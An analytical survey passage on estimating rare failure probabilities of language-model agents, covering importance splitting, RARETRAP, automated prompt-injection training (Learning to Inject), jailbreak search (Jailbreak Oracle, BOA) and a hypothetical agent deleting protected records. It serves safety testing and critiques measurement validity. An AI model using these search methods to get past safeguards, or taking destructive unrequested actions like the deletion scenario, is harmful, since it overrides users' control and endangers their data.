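A tester usually doesn't know where the evenly spaced levels are, since that depends on the very probabilities the test is supposed to find. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007, places the levels during the test:

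1. Run n trials to the end and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Set the level so that the best k trials are above it, and keep those k.
3. Replace each of the others with a copy of a kept trial, cut off at the moment it first reached the level and continued with new randomness.
4. Repeat until the next level would lie beyond the failure threshold. If this took N rounds and a share r of the final set failed, the estimate is r × (k/n)^N.

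Cérou and Guyader tested the algorithm on a random process that drifts towards zero and has a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reaching 12 before zero. With 20,000 trials, the estimate was within about 5% of the exact value. Plain sampling would need about 1.7 trillion trials to get a standard deviation of 5% of the exact value.

They also proved that as the number of trials grows, the relative variance approaches that of fixed-level splitting with evenly spaced levels. A tester who sets the levels by hand gets that variance only if they guess the levels correctly. The only extra work is sorting the scores, which is trivial next to running an agent. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) adds that the estimate is right on average however many trials the tester discards per round, if the replacements are exact draws from the distribution above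 the level.

The proof by Cérou and Guyader covers a process whose state is a single number that changes continuously. Every trial that reaches a level has exactly that value, so all of them have the same chance of going on to fail. An agent's state is its whole transcript and environment, which the score reduces to one number, so trials with the same score can have different chances of failing. The guarantee about variance therefore doesn't automatically apply to agents.

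### New trials from small changes

Copying a trial partway through makes sense only if the trial unfolds over time and randomness after the copy can change the outcome. If the target model always takes its most probable next token and the tools behave predictably, every copy of a saved run does the same thing. Only the choice of input is then random, so the tester needs new inputs that score above the current level.

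*Subset simulation* produces these by making small changes to inputs that are already there. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, developed it for structural engineering and demonstrated it on a five-storey building in a random earthquake. It uses the same product of conditional probabilities as splitting. To fill a level, the tester takes a surviving input and repeats two steps:

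- Propose a slightly changed input. If it is at least as probable as the old one under the reference distribution, keep the proposal. If it is less probable, keep it only with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
- Run the target on the proposal. If the score is still above the level, the changed input joins the set. Otherwise the old input counts a second time.

This is a Markov chain, because each input depends only on the one before it. The first step keeps the chain from drifting towards inputs that are very unlikely under the reference distribution, and the second keeps it above the level. Over many steps, the chain visits inputs in the same proportions as if the tester had sampled from the reference distribution and discarded everything below the level.

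Successive inputs in a chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones, and the variance formula above underestimates the error. The chain may also never cross from one group of failing inputs to another. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library, points to known counterexamples in which the estimate does not converge to the true failure probability.

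### Using the verdict itself as the score

Suppose the tester of the file-store agent has only the verdict, 1 or 0, as a score. There is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 runs all score 0. A level at 0 then keeps every run, and any higher level keeps none. The verdict defines no intermediate event between starting a run and failing, so the product has only one factor, the failure probability. The tester can only start more runs from the beginning, which is plain sampling.

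A program that always keeps the "best" 100 of 1,000 runs without checking for ties can do worse. It will pick 100 of the tied runs at random and multiply the estimate by 0.1. After four such rounds, it has reduced the estimate by a factor of 10,000 without getting any closer to a deletion.

Coarse scores cause a milder form of the same trouble. If the score is the number of steps taken, about 900 of 1,000 runs score 0. An adaptive program that keeps the best 200 would set its first level at 0 and make no progress. It can fix this by raising the level to 1, the next score that occurs, and multiplying its probability estimate by the share of runs that reached that level, about 0.1.

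The definition of some yes-or-no failures supplies the levels. In *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel builds levels from the logical parts of the property under test, much as "opened, drafted and ran" splits the file-store failure into three. The aim is for a partial run that is more likely to satisfy the property to score at least as high as one that is less likely to. Jegourel also suggests refining coarse levels by the length of the run, because in some systems the shortest paths to a rare event are the most likely. An agent that opened the folder in its second action would then score higher than one that took fifty actions to open it.

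### What splitting needs from an agent test

The tester has to state the reference distribution and be able to sample from it. A collection of hand-written attack prompts is not enough unless the tester says how often each occurs.

The score has to rank trials that haven't failed. Splitting by restart needs a score that can be computed on unfinished runs. Subset simulation can wait until a run has ended to score it, but slightly changed inputs must tend to get similar scores. If changing one word of the instruction changes the score unpredictably, almost every proposal falls below the level and the chain rarely moves.

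Like go-explore, splitting by restart depends on copying a run exactly, partway through. For the file store, each copy must include the files, permissions and log as well as the transcript. The copies must not share anything they can alter. Otherwise, if one copy deletes the records, another can't. In AISI's cyber evaluation, later agents found and used what an earlier one had left on GitHub, so copies of those runs would have affected each other. Actions on outside systems are even harder to handle, since a tester can't unsend an email to a real person.

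Subset simulation avoids the copying by rerunning the agent from the start on each new input, which costs a complete run every time.

### RARETRAP: response length as both failure and score

Eshra and colleagues obtained their estimates for overlong responses with a form of subset simulation they call RARETRAP. Response length guides the search and also defines the failure, with a threshold of 20,000 tokens. A second set of tests uses repetition in the same way. Its score is 1 minus the product of the shares of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences that are distinct, and the threshold is 0.99. In both cases the failure is defined by a high score, so a higher score is always closer to failure.

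There is no obvious way to make a "small change" to text, so RARETRAP builds each prompt from 200 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, a fixed random rotation and projection turn those numbers into a point in the space where a small surrogate model represents its tokens. The token nearest to that point fills the position. A small enough change to the numbers leaves most of the prompt intact. The normal distribution over the numbers also determines the probability of every prompt, which gives an explicit reference distribution. The target model receives only the text, so the method works through a commercial interface.

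The first set contains 1,000 prompts. RARETRAP keeps the 100 with the highest scores and makes nine new prompts from each by the chain moves described above, which takes 900 responses per level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with the failure threshold lowered to 6,000 tokens, the levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the last set, 23.3% of the prompts reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would be expected to find about one failure. At high effort and the usual threshold, the estimate for the same model was 0.000335. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, it was 0.0131.

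The headline claim that RARETRAP needs "as few as 200 evaluations" refers to 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The failure was so common in those 16 tests that the program stopped at the direct count, so the claim has little to do with splitting.

Across the ten open-weight models, the estimated probability of an overlong response to prompts from the same surrogate ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The paper's discussion gives 0.39%, for Qwen3-14B, as the lowest figure, but its results list the 0.13%. These figures are not rates for actual use, because the prompts were strings of characters from various scripts with no clear request. The models often wrote that the text was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, and then kept writing until they reached the limit.

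For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the levels were 637 and 1,267 tokens, and 93% of the last set ran to 20,000. Responses that don't stop early tend not to stop at all, so moderate length is a useful signal of extreme length. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search worked partly by finding prompts that got past the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts but only about 30% of those in the fourth set.

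To check the accuracy of RARETRAP's estimates, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four configurations and compared the results with plain sampling. The averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals from plain sampling. The researchers do not claim accuracy for probabilities below the range they compared.

Their results also allow a rough check on single estimates. A stricter threshold can't make a failure more likely, since every response of 32,768 tokens also exceeds 20,000. Yet for Qwen3-14B, raising the threshold from 20,000 to 32,768 raised the estimate from 0.39% to 0.76%. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, raising the threshold to 100,000 raised it from 0.93% to 1.5%. Sampling error could explain this, as could a new draw of the random rotations, which would have changed the reference distribution. Either way, a single estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude.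 Details of the prompt generator affect the estimate even more. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 1% to 0.086% as the prompt grew from 20 positions to 80.

Tied scores were a problem even here. In one test of Qwen3-14B that used 100 random numbers instead of 200, the level stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds. The formula multiplies the probability estimate by 0.1 for every round, even one that makes no progress. Eshra and colleagues give no probability for that test and acknowledge that ties can bias the method.

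### Much rarer events, inside small models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It uses a benchmark by Wu and Hilton (2025), in which a small language model is given a random string of tokens and the rare event is that the model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. The benchmark covers three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of input strings. The true probabilities come from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. The event is harmless and consists of a single token rather than a trajectory, but the large sample makes it possible to check the estimates.

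According to Parulekar and Liu, Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling over inputs (ITGIS and MHIS), searches for strings that trigger the target token and reweights them. For the rarest tokens, it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The second, QLD, works with activations, the internal numbers that the model computes from its input. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so 1,000 activations yield a million artificial ones. This avoids estimates of zero, but QLD treats the two parts as independent when they aren't, and it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

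Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, is adaptive multilevel splitting on activations. The score is the target token's *logit* (the number from which the model computes a token's probability) minus the highest logit of any other token. The event happens when this margin reaches zero. As with response length, the score defines the event and is informative long before the event occurs. The method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs and keeps the highest-scoring 40% at each level. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves every copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below the level. At 40% per level, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

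To decide which steps to accept, GA-AMLS needs the probability of any given activation, which nobody knows. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a normal distribution, to 65,536 observed activations. The method then estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution instead of the true one, and some of the activations it visits may not correspond to any text. The choice of distribution matters a great deal in the tails. On the hardest set of inputs, estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 11 of 12 test tokens with a normal distribution, but for only one with their standard Student-t distribution. Their diagnostics suggest that the random steps explored each level well enough, so more computing would probably not have helped.

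### When an estimate is exactly zero

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error, and an estimate of zero breaks the usual ones. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is infinite at p̂ = 0. They dealt with this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester facing a real rare failure doesn't have those.

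The Itakura–Saito loss also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For a factor of a thousand, the losses are 5.9 and 992.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that makes this imbalance adjustable:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give about the same loss. At α = 2, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. The table shows the average loss of the two activation methods over the eight input distributions; lower is better.

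| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

With balanced penalties, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD for the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same loss for the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily (α = 2), QLD has the lower loss for every model on every input distribution. GA-AMLS is usually closer to the truth, but its average loss in this setting is dominated by occasional estimates that are thousands of times too low. A single input distribution accounts for 93% of its total loss on the two-layer model. QLD avoids such errors because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods, which produce many estimates of zero, have much higher average losses than either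 method in both settings.

The better method depends on what the estimate is for. A tester who must not miss a catastrophic failure may accept false alarms and prefer QLD, which also runs 300 to 400 times faster than GA-AMLS. A tester who wants to rank many failures by likelihood may find GA-AMLS more useful because its estimates are less biased.

Even the true probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain when they are very small. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. It kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

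## Black-box search for failures of language-model agents

Parulekar and Liu could tell how close a small model was to a rare event by reading its logits. People who test a commercial agent usually see only its inputs and outputs, so they rely on *black-box search*. In most of these searches, a program proposes inputs or scenarios, runs the agent on them, scores the trajectories, keeps the inputs with the highest scores and varies them for the next round. The aim is normally to find as many failures as possible, or the most severe ones, rather than to find the most likely failure or estimate the failure probability.

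*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop for question-answering systems, including a BMW in-car assistant that recommends places to go. The program describes each test by a list of features, such as the type of venue, the minimum rating, the speaker's politeness and the misspellings, instead of varying sentences directly. A language model writes a request that fits the list, the assistant answers, and a judge scores the answer. The program then picks high-scoring lists, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and starts the next round of 20 tests. The navigation tests allow 11.7 million combinations of features, too many to try them all. With about 1,000 tests per run, the search found 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

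STELLAR decides whether an answer is a failure by applying a rule to the same scores that guide its search. If the judge scores an answer as worse than it is, the search looks for similar answers and then counts them as failures.

### Four kinds of score

Testers of agents mostly use four kinds of score. The table applies each of them to the file-store agent.

| Score | In the file store | For a run without a deletion |
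|---|---|---|
| Programmatic yes-or-no check | Does the log contain a deletion of a protected record? | Always 0 |
| Progress through required steps | How many of the three steps did the agent take? | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Judge's severity rating | How dangerous was this run, from 0 to 100? | Any number the judge chooses |
| Judge's comparison | Which of these two attempts came closer to a deletion? | A preference, with no fixed scale |

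A programmatic check takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it gives a search no guidance until the first failure. Some programs can give a graded score when the agent's output is structured data. In the navigation tests, for example, Sorokin and colleagues could compare the recommended venue with the request field by field.

Counting steps works only if the tester knows the route to the failure. If the agent can also delete the records with a clean-up script that never opens the folder, a run on that route scores 0 until it fails. A judge can recognise danger on a route nobody listed, but the rating then depends on what the judge considers dangerous.

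Comparing two attempts is easier for the judge than scoring each one, because it only has to rank them, but the results don't share a scale. If attempt B beats A and C beats B, the tester knows the order but not how close C is to a failure. Importance splitting needs fixed levels, which a list of pairwise wins doesn't provide.

### Searching on a severity rating

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) uses a score for each response to choose the next step of the search. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings of several judges with the output of a detector of private data. Below 50, the program drops the prompt and samples elsewhere in a collection of about 128,000 hostile prompts. Between 50 and 80 it tries similar prompts, and from 80 up to 100 it rewrites the prompt more aggressively. At 100 it moves on to another prompt, because the current one cannot score any higher.

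Pai and colleagues ran three versions of the system for ten rounds each against Gemini 2.5 Flash to see which parts mattered. The full system had a mean score of 79.76, compared with 42.86 without rewriting and 54.79 with rewriting alone. The full system reached 100 three times, the version without rewriting reached it once, and the version with rewriting alone never did. Each version had only one run, so chance could account for much of the difference.

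Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge and the model that rewrote the prompts. The hundred-point scale was coarse in practice: 11 of the 30 scores were between 53 and 54, and a search that compares nearly identical scores has little to guide it. A mean score of 80 also does not mean that the agent failed 80% of the time. In a separate check, a dummy agent that agreed to everything averaged only 69.1 on hostile prompts, less than the real model scored under the full search. Pai and colleagues describe the scores as a relative measure for debugging.

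### Adding a comparison to a yes-or-no check

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. The attack succeeds only if the agent makes a particular tool call with the right details, so a program can check for success exactly, but almost every random attempt fails. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) combines this sparse signal with a judge's comparison.

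They trained a small language model to write the planted text, using reinforcement learning. For each task, the model writes a group of attempts, and training shifts it towards the attempts that earned more reward than the group's average. If all of them fail and the reward is only the yes-or-no result, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum of three terms:

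- whether the agent carried out the planted instruction;
- whether it still completed the user's own task, if the tester can observe that;
- the probability that a judge, GPT-4o-mini, assigns to the new attempt being more effective than the best one so far.

The third term varies even when every attempt has failed. Its weight changes during training so that it helps early on without outweighing real successes later.

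This judge compares the two texts using the attacker's goal and the user's task, without seeing what the agent did. It can therefore predict which text should work better, but can't measure how close either came to succeeding. The scores are also hard to compare over time because the reference changes. A probability of 0.95 against a weak early attempt may represent less progress than 0.8 against a strong later one, yet the algorithm replaces its reference only when the total reward exceeds the previous best.

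Chen and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and planted goal. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 58.00%, compared with 23.60% for the best hand-written template. Against GPT-5-nano the figures were 11.49% and 1.60%. They then removed parts of the method on the banking tasks:

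| Version | Success, GPT-4.1-nano | Success, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| No comparison | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| No training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Neither | 90.51% | 17.36% |

The comparison made little difference for the easier target, where the yes-or-no check already returned plenty of successes. For the harder target, it added almost 12 percentage points to the success rate, but only with training. Without training, it added about 2 points for GPT-5-nano, and the rate for GPT-4.1-nano was slightly lower with the comparison than without it. The comparison seems to help mainly by giving the learner something to learn from until successes appear, and much less by picking the best of a batch.

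Even the harder target gave in often enough for a 25% success rate without any comparison. The experiment doesn't tell us whether the judge could guide a search to a failure that is a thousand times rarer. (Other researchers get a denser signal by practising on weaker targets.)

### Searching on wrong answers

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, guided the search with more information than a numerical score. An evaluator model reads questions that the target model answered correctly and incorrectly, along with the target's written reasoning. It then proposes a hypothesis about the target's weaknesses and writes a new question to test it. On legal questions, knowing which answers were wrong helped the evaluator write much harder questions, and seeing the reasoning helped further. On a test of factual accuracy, seeing the reasoning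 made no difference.

A search that rewards wrong answers also rewards bad questions, so a second model checks each question for correctness, difficulty and fit with the subject, and rejects 40% to 70% of them. A separate novelty check rejects another 20% to 50%. In a small test of the judge on 20 factual questions, the majority of 20 human labellers agreed with it on every question, although the labellers agreed with one another only 71% of the time on average.

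For forecasting, Brown and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a graded inconsistency score, which needs no correct answer. They ask the model for the probability of A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability of both. The first two should multiply to the third. If a model answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the product is 0.2 and the gap is 0.1. The score divides the gap by a term that adjusts for the size of the probabilities, which gives about 0.18 here. Questions from the adaptive search produced about twice as much inconsistency as the original set. Replacing the evaluator, Llama 3.1 70B, with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised GPT-4o's score from 0.33 to 0.62.

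This score works like a miss distance because it is measured and can rise gradually. But it measures incoherent forecasts, and doesn't help find a deletion.

### What changes from a physical simulator

Two aircraft 600 feet apart are generally closer to a collision than two 2,000 feet apart, but text has no such natural measure of distance from a failure. "I will delete the folder" and "I will not delete the folder" differ by one word, yet only the first describes a disastrous action. Every score for an agent's text therefore relies on someone's or a judge's theory of what leads to the failure.

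The same input also gives different trajectories. In adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues could repeat a run exactly by setting the simulator's random seed, but testers can rarely do this with a commercial model. Suppose a tester tries 20 rewordings of the file-store instruction, once each, and none of them changes the 10% chance that the agent opens the protected folder. The agent will open it in two runs on average, and there is an 88% chance that it will do so at least once. A search that keeps the highest scores will keep those wordings and build on them, although they are no better than the rest. Repeating each promising input would expose most of these flukes, but it would require more runs. Brown and colleagues had the same problem with forecasts and took several from the target for each question.

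Stateful environments are hard to copy, for the same reasons that splitting by restart is difficult. Many searches avoid copying them by starting every run from the beginning, so they can't continue a trajectory that was already halfway to a failure. They can only try another input, which may not get the agent that far again.

### A success rate under search is not a failure probability

An open-ended search also has no reference distribution. It chooses inputs based on which earlier ones scored well, with no estimate of how often real users would send similar ones. The share of attempts in which the agent fails, or of targets with at least one failure, therefore depends as much on the search as on the agent.

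Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how large the effect can be. They examine a study in which two attacks on a Llama 2 model had success rates of 89% and 31%, but the two figures measure different things. The 31% was the share of prompts that succeeded with a single response. For the 89%, the researchers sampled 392 responses per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and counted the prompt as a success if that response was harmful. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response per try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

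A smaller Llama 2 model also answered 160 prompts from another study, 50 times each, with very random sampling and no attack. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. The original study reported a rate of 88% for the best of 17 dedicated attacks. The judges weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of an attack's apparent power can come from the number of tries.

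The success rates that Chen and colleagues report were also measured under search. If a task counts as a success when any of 260 attempts works, and the attempts were independent, a 0.18% chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce the 36.57% reported for GPT-5-nano.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what counts as success, a distribution of goals and the attack conditions before comparing rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that their diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't identify where more data would close the gap in the evidence. More data can't close that gap for a search without a reference distribution, because extra attempts give a more precise estimate of how well the search performs but leave the probability of failure in ordinary use unknown.

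### Why the most likely path is a poor target for text

A tester with access to token probabilities could look for a language-model agent's most likely failing trajectory, as adaptive stress testing does in a simulator, but the result would often be misleading.

Suppose that an agent can delete the protected records in two ways. It can write a short justification, in any of a thousand wordings, and then delete the folder. Each wording has a probability of 10⁻⁷. Or it can run a clean-up command, always worded the same way, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The thousand wordings add up to 10⁻⁴, so the agent fails that way ten times as often. A perfect most-likely-path search returns the clean-up command, because that trajectory is a hundred times as likely as any one of the others. Fixing that failure would remove one eleventh of the total failure probability.

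The search also favours short failures, because each token multiplies the trajectory's probability by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token trajectory has a probability of about 1%, and a 200-token trajectory has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The longer trajectory may belong to a more common kind of failure, but the search cannot detect this.

Grouping trajectories by what the agent did, regardless of wording, would give engineers a more useful ranking. The tester would then have to estimate each group's total probability by adding up the probabilities of many wordings, most of which never came up in the search.

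### Jailbreak Oracle: a likelihood budget for one reply

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, dealt with the length problem for single replies. Their *Jailbreak Oracle* holds the prompt fixed and searches through the model's possible replies for one that a judge considers harmful. It only accepts replies that are likely enough for their length. The limit for a reply of n tokens is

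τ(n) = ε × Lₙ,

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of a reply sampled from the model, and ε is a number that the tester chooses. At ε = 1, a harmful reply has to be at least as likely as this average. At ε = 10⁻⁴, it can be ten thousand times less likely.

The program begins with ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it searches the tree of possible replies token by token. To score an unfinished reply, it generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens and averages the judge's ratings, since a yes-or-no verdict on half a sentence is of little use. It keeps the unfinished replies in a queue and explores the highest-scoring ones first. When generating continuations, it chooses the first 20 tokens uniformly at random from all permitted tokens, because a model's opening words tend to determine whether it refuses.

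Lin and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes per request and ε = 10⁻⁴. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program found a harmful reply to 31 requests, compared with 15 for plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The gains were smaller for the other models. For Llama 2 7B, the program found harmful replies to nine requests instead of five, an improvement of about 80%.

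With a budget of ε = 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, the program found harmful replies to 12.50% of the requests. The share rose to 24.22% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 31.25% at ε = 10⁻⁸. Many of the harmful replies were therefore less likely than average, and a strict budget would have excluded them.

These percentages are the share of requests for which the program found at least one harmful reply, not how often the model gives one. Lin and colleagues say ε = 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a jailbreak that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but the limit is ε multiplied by Lₙ. If Lₙ is one in a thousand for 20-token replies, a particular reply at the limit appears once in 10 million generations. Harmful replies could still be common in total if there are enough different ones.

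Many unsuccessful searches are also inconclusive because they run out of time, though the number varies by model. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 of the 128 searches ran out of time, and only eight exhausted the permitted replies without finding a harmful one. For Llama 3.1 70B, 53 ran out of time and 58 exhausted the permitted replies. The discovery rate also depends on how the model picks its tokens. It rose above 90% when Lin and colleagues made the same model choose from a fixed number of top candidates at each step.

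### BOA: searching whole agent trajectories

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to agents that use tools. Its program, BOA, must search through several turns of perhaps hundreds of tokens each. If BOA called the judge after every token, it would run out of time before the agent called a single tool, so it advances in chunks of four tokens.

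Within a turn, the possible chunks form a tree with up to ten branches at each point. The program generates five 100-token continuations of each new chunk and uses the judge's scores for them to estimate how safe that branch is. It prioritizes variety near the start of the turn and then moves the least safe branches to the front of the queue. When a branch ends in a tool call, the program executes the call, adds the result to the transcript and starts a new tree for the next turn. Across turns, it searches level by level and drops branches that fall below the likelihood budget. It scores each branching point by averaging the scores of its branches, weighted by their probabilities, and repeats this up the tree to the root.

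BOA assumes that a tool always returns the same result for the same call. It also counts malformed tool calls as safe, because they never reach the environment.

To choose prompts for their experiments, Lin and colleagues first ran four open-weight models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of agent safety tests, with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. They selected some prompts on which all four models had been safe, some on which all four had been unsafe, and some on which the models had differed. They describe taking six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would give 48, but they report 72. Each prompt had a ten-minute budget. The judge was the benchmark's own safety evaluator.

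Qwen2.5 32B had a mean safety score of 0.53 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.52. On the prompts where the greedy runs of all four models had been safe, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88, so on average 12% of the trajectories that BOA explored there were unsafe. A single greedy run therefore misses failures that the agent can produce. On the prompts where the models' greedy runs had differed, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.55 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18.

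It is less clear that a search was needed to find these failures. The experiments compare the search only with one greedy run per prompt, although the paper's abstract also claims an advantage over sampled evaluations. Lin and colleagues estimate that, for most of the models, the search used as many tokens per prompt as 10 to 20 ordinary samples. If 12% of ordinary runs were unsafe, 20 runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one unsafe run. For Llama 3.1 70B, the search used an average of just 1,100 tokens per prompt. If that figure includes the continuations, it is enough to score about two chunks.

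They also used the scores to compare defences on seven prompt-injection cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, a defence designed for injections raised the score from 0.396 to 0.825, while a generic one lowered it to 0.327. The increase is large enough to be of interest even with seven cases, but the decrease could easily be noise.

### Is BOA's safety score a probability?

Lin and colleagues describe the safety score as the probability that the agent stays safe, but their formal definition covers only trajectories within the likelihood budget. It divides the total probability of the safe trajectories in that set by the total probability of the whole set. This excludes trajectories below the budget, which for text can be most of what the agent does.

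An agent that usually fails can still get a perfect safety score of 1 under the formal definition. For example, an agent might give one fixed refusal in 10% of its runs and take a harmful action in the other 90%, with a million equally likely wordings of the same length as the refusal. Each harmful trajectory then has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The average probability L of a sampled trajectory is almost exactly 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the refusal dominates it. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the limit εL is 10⁻⁶. Every harmful trajectory falls just below this limit, so the score counts none of them. The length-relative budget corrects for long trajectories, but not for many wordings.

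The experiments report a different measure, the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. Suppose BOA explores ten trajectories, five safe ones that make up 99% of their combined probability and five unsafe ones that make up 1%. The probability-weighted score is 0.99, but the simple fraction is 0.5. Because the queue prioritizes unsafe branches, the fraction tends to make an agent look more dangerous than it is. It also depends on how long the search runs and how wide the tree is, so it isn't an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. Lin and colleagues don't state the value of ε for these experiments, which makes the scores even harder to interpret.

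BOA's score is more useful for ranking agents or defences under identical settings, and engineers can examine each unsafe trajectory it finds. But BOA needs the target's token probabilities and control over how the target picks tokens, so it isn't strictly a black-box method. Testers can use it on open-weight models, but not on a commercial agent that returns only text and tool calls.

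## The ideal score: the chance of failure from the current point

Jailbreak Oracle and BOA score an unfinished trajectory by continuing it several times and averaging the judge's ratings of the results. Their scores therefore reflect where the trajectory is likely to go, not only what it already contains. The exact version of this idea is the best possible score for importance splitting. It is the *eventual-failure probability*, the chance that a partial trajectory x ends in a failure if the agent carries on normally:

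h(x) = P(the complete trajectory fails | it begins with x).

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prefix value function, where x is the beginning of a model's response. Chemists call it the *committor*. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino, 2026) defines it as the probability that a system, such as a folding protein, reaches a new stable state before it returns to the old one. For an agent, the new state corresponds to failing and the old state to finishing without a failure.

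### Working backwards from the end

For a complete trajectory, h is 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. At any earlier point, h is the average of its values after the next step, weighted by how likely each step is:

h(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(xy),

where y runs over the possible next steps and xy is x followed by y. In the file store, an agent that has drafted the delete command runs it with probability 0.02, so h is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. One step earlier, with the folder open, h is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. At the start, it is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

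A tester can measure h at a single point by restarting a saved run from that point many times and counting the failures. Anthropic did this when it replayed the GitHub incident. At the same point in the transcript, h was about 0.83 for Mythos 5 and at most 0.13 for the three other models. The ideal score therefore depends on the agent as well as the transcript.

The recursion adds up the probabilities of every route to the failure. A search for the most likely failure would instead need the probability of the single most likely route. In the earlier example, the thousand justifications together make up most of the sum, even though the one clean-up command is the most likely route. So the best score for estimating a failure probability can lead a search for the most likely route down the wrong branch.

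### Why it is the best guide for splitting

A splitting estimate varies partly because runs pass each stage by luck, and partly because the runs saved at one level can have different chances of failure. The ideal score removes this second source of variation. In the earlier example, only one in ten of the runs that opened the folder could go on to draft the command. Those runs have an h of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and the others have an h of 0, so a level at 0.01 would keep and copy only the runs that could fail.

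*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that, when the number of runs is large, adaptive multilevel splitting has its lowest possible variance if the score is the probability of eventual failure. The worst possible score gives twice the variance of plain sampling with the same number of runs. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 runs kept going throughout, the relative error is about 10% with the ideal score and 450% with the worst, compared with 316% for plain sampling. Splitting also takes more computation than plain sampling for the same number of runs, because it keeps restarting them. A bad score can therefore waste the effort, but it can only increase the variance by a limited amount, whereas a badly chosen distribution can make the variance of importance sampling infinite.

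### Order is enough for splitting, but not for a reward

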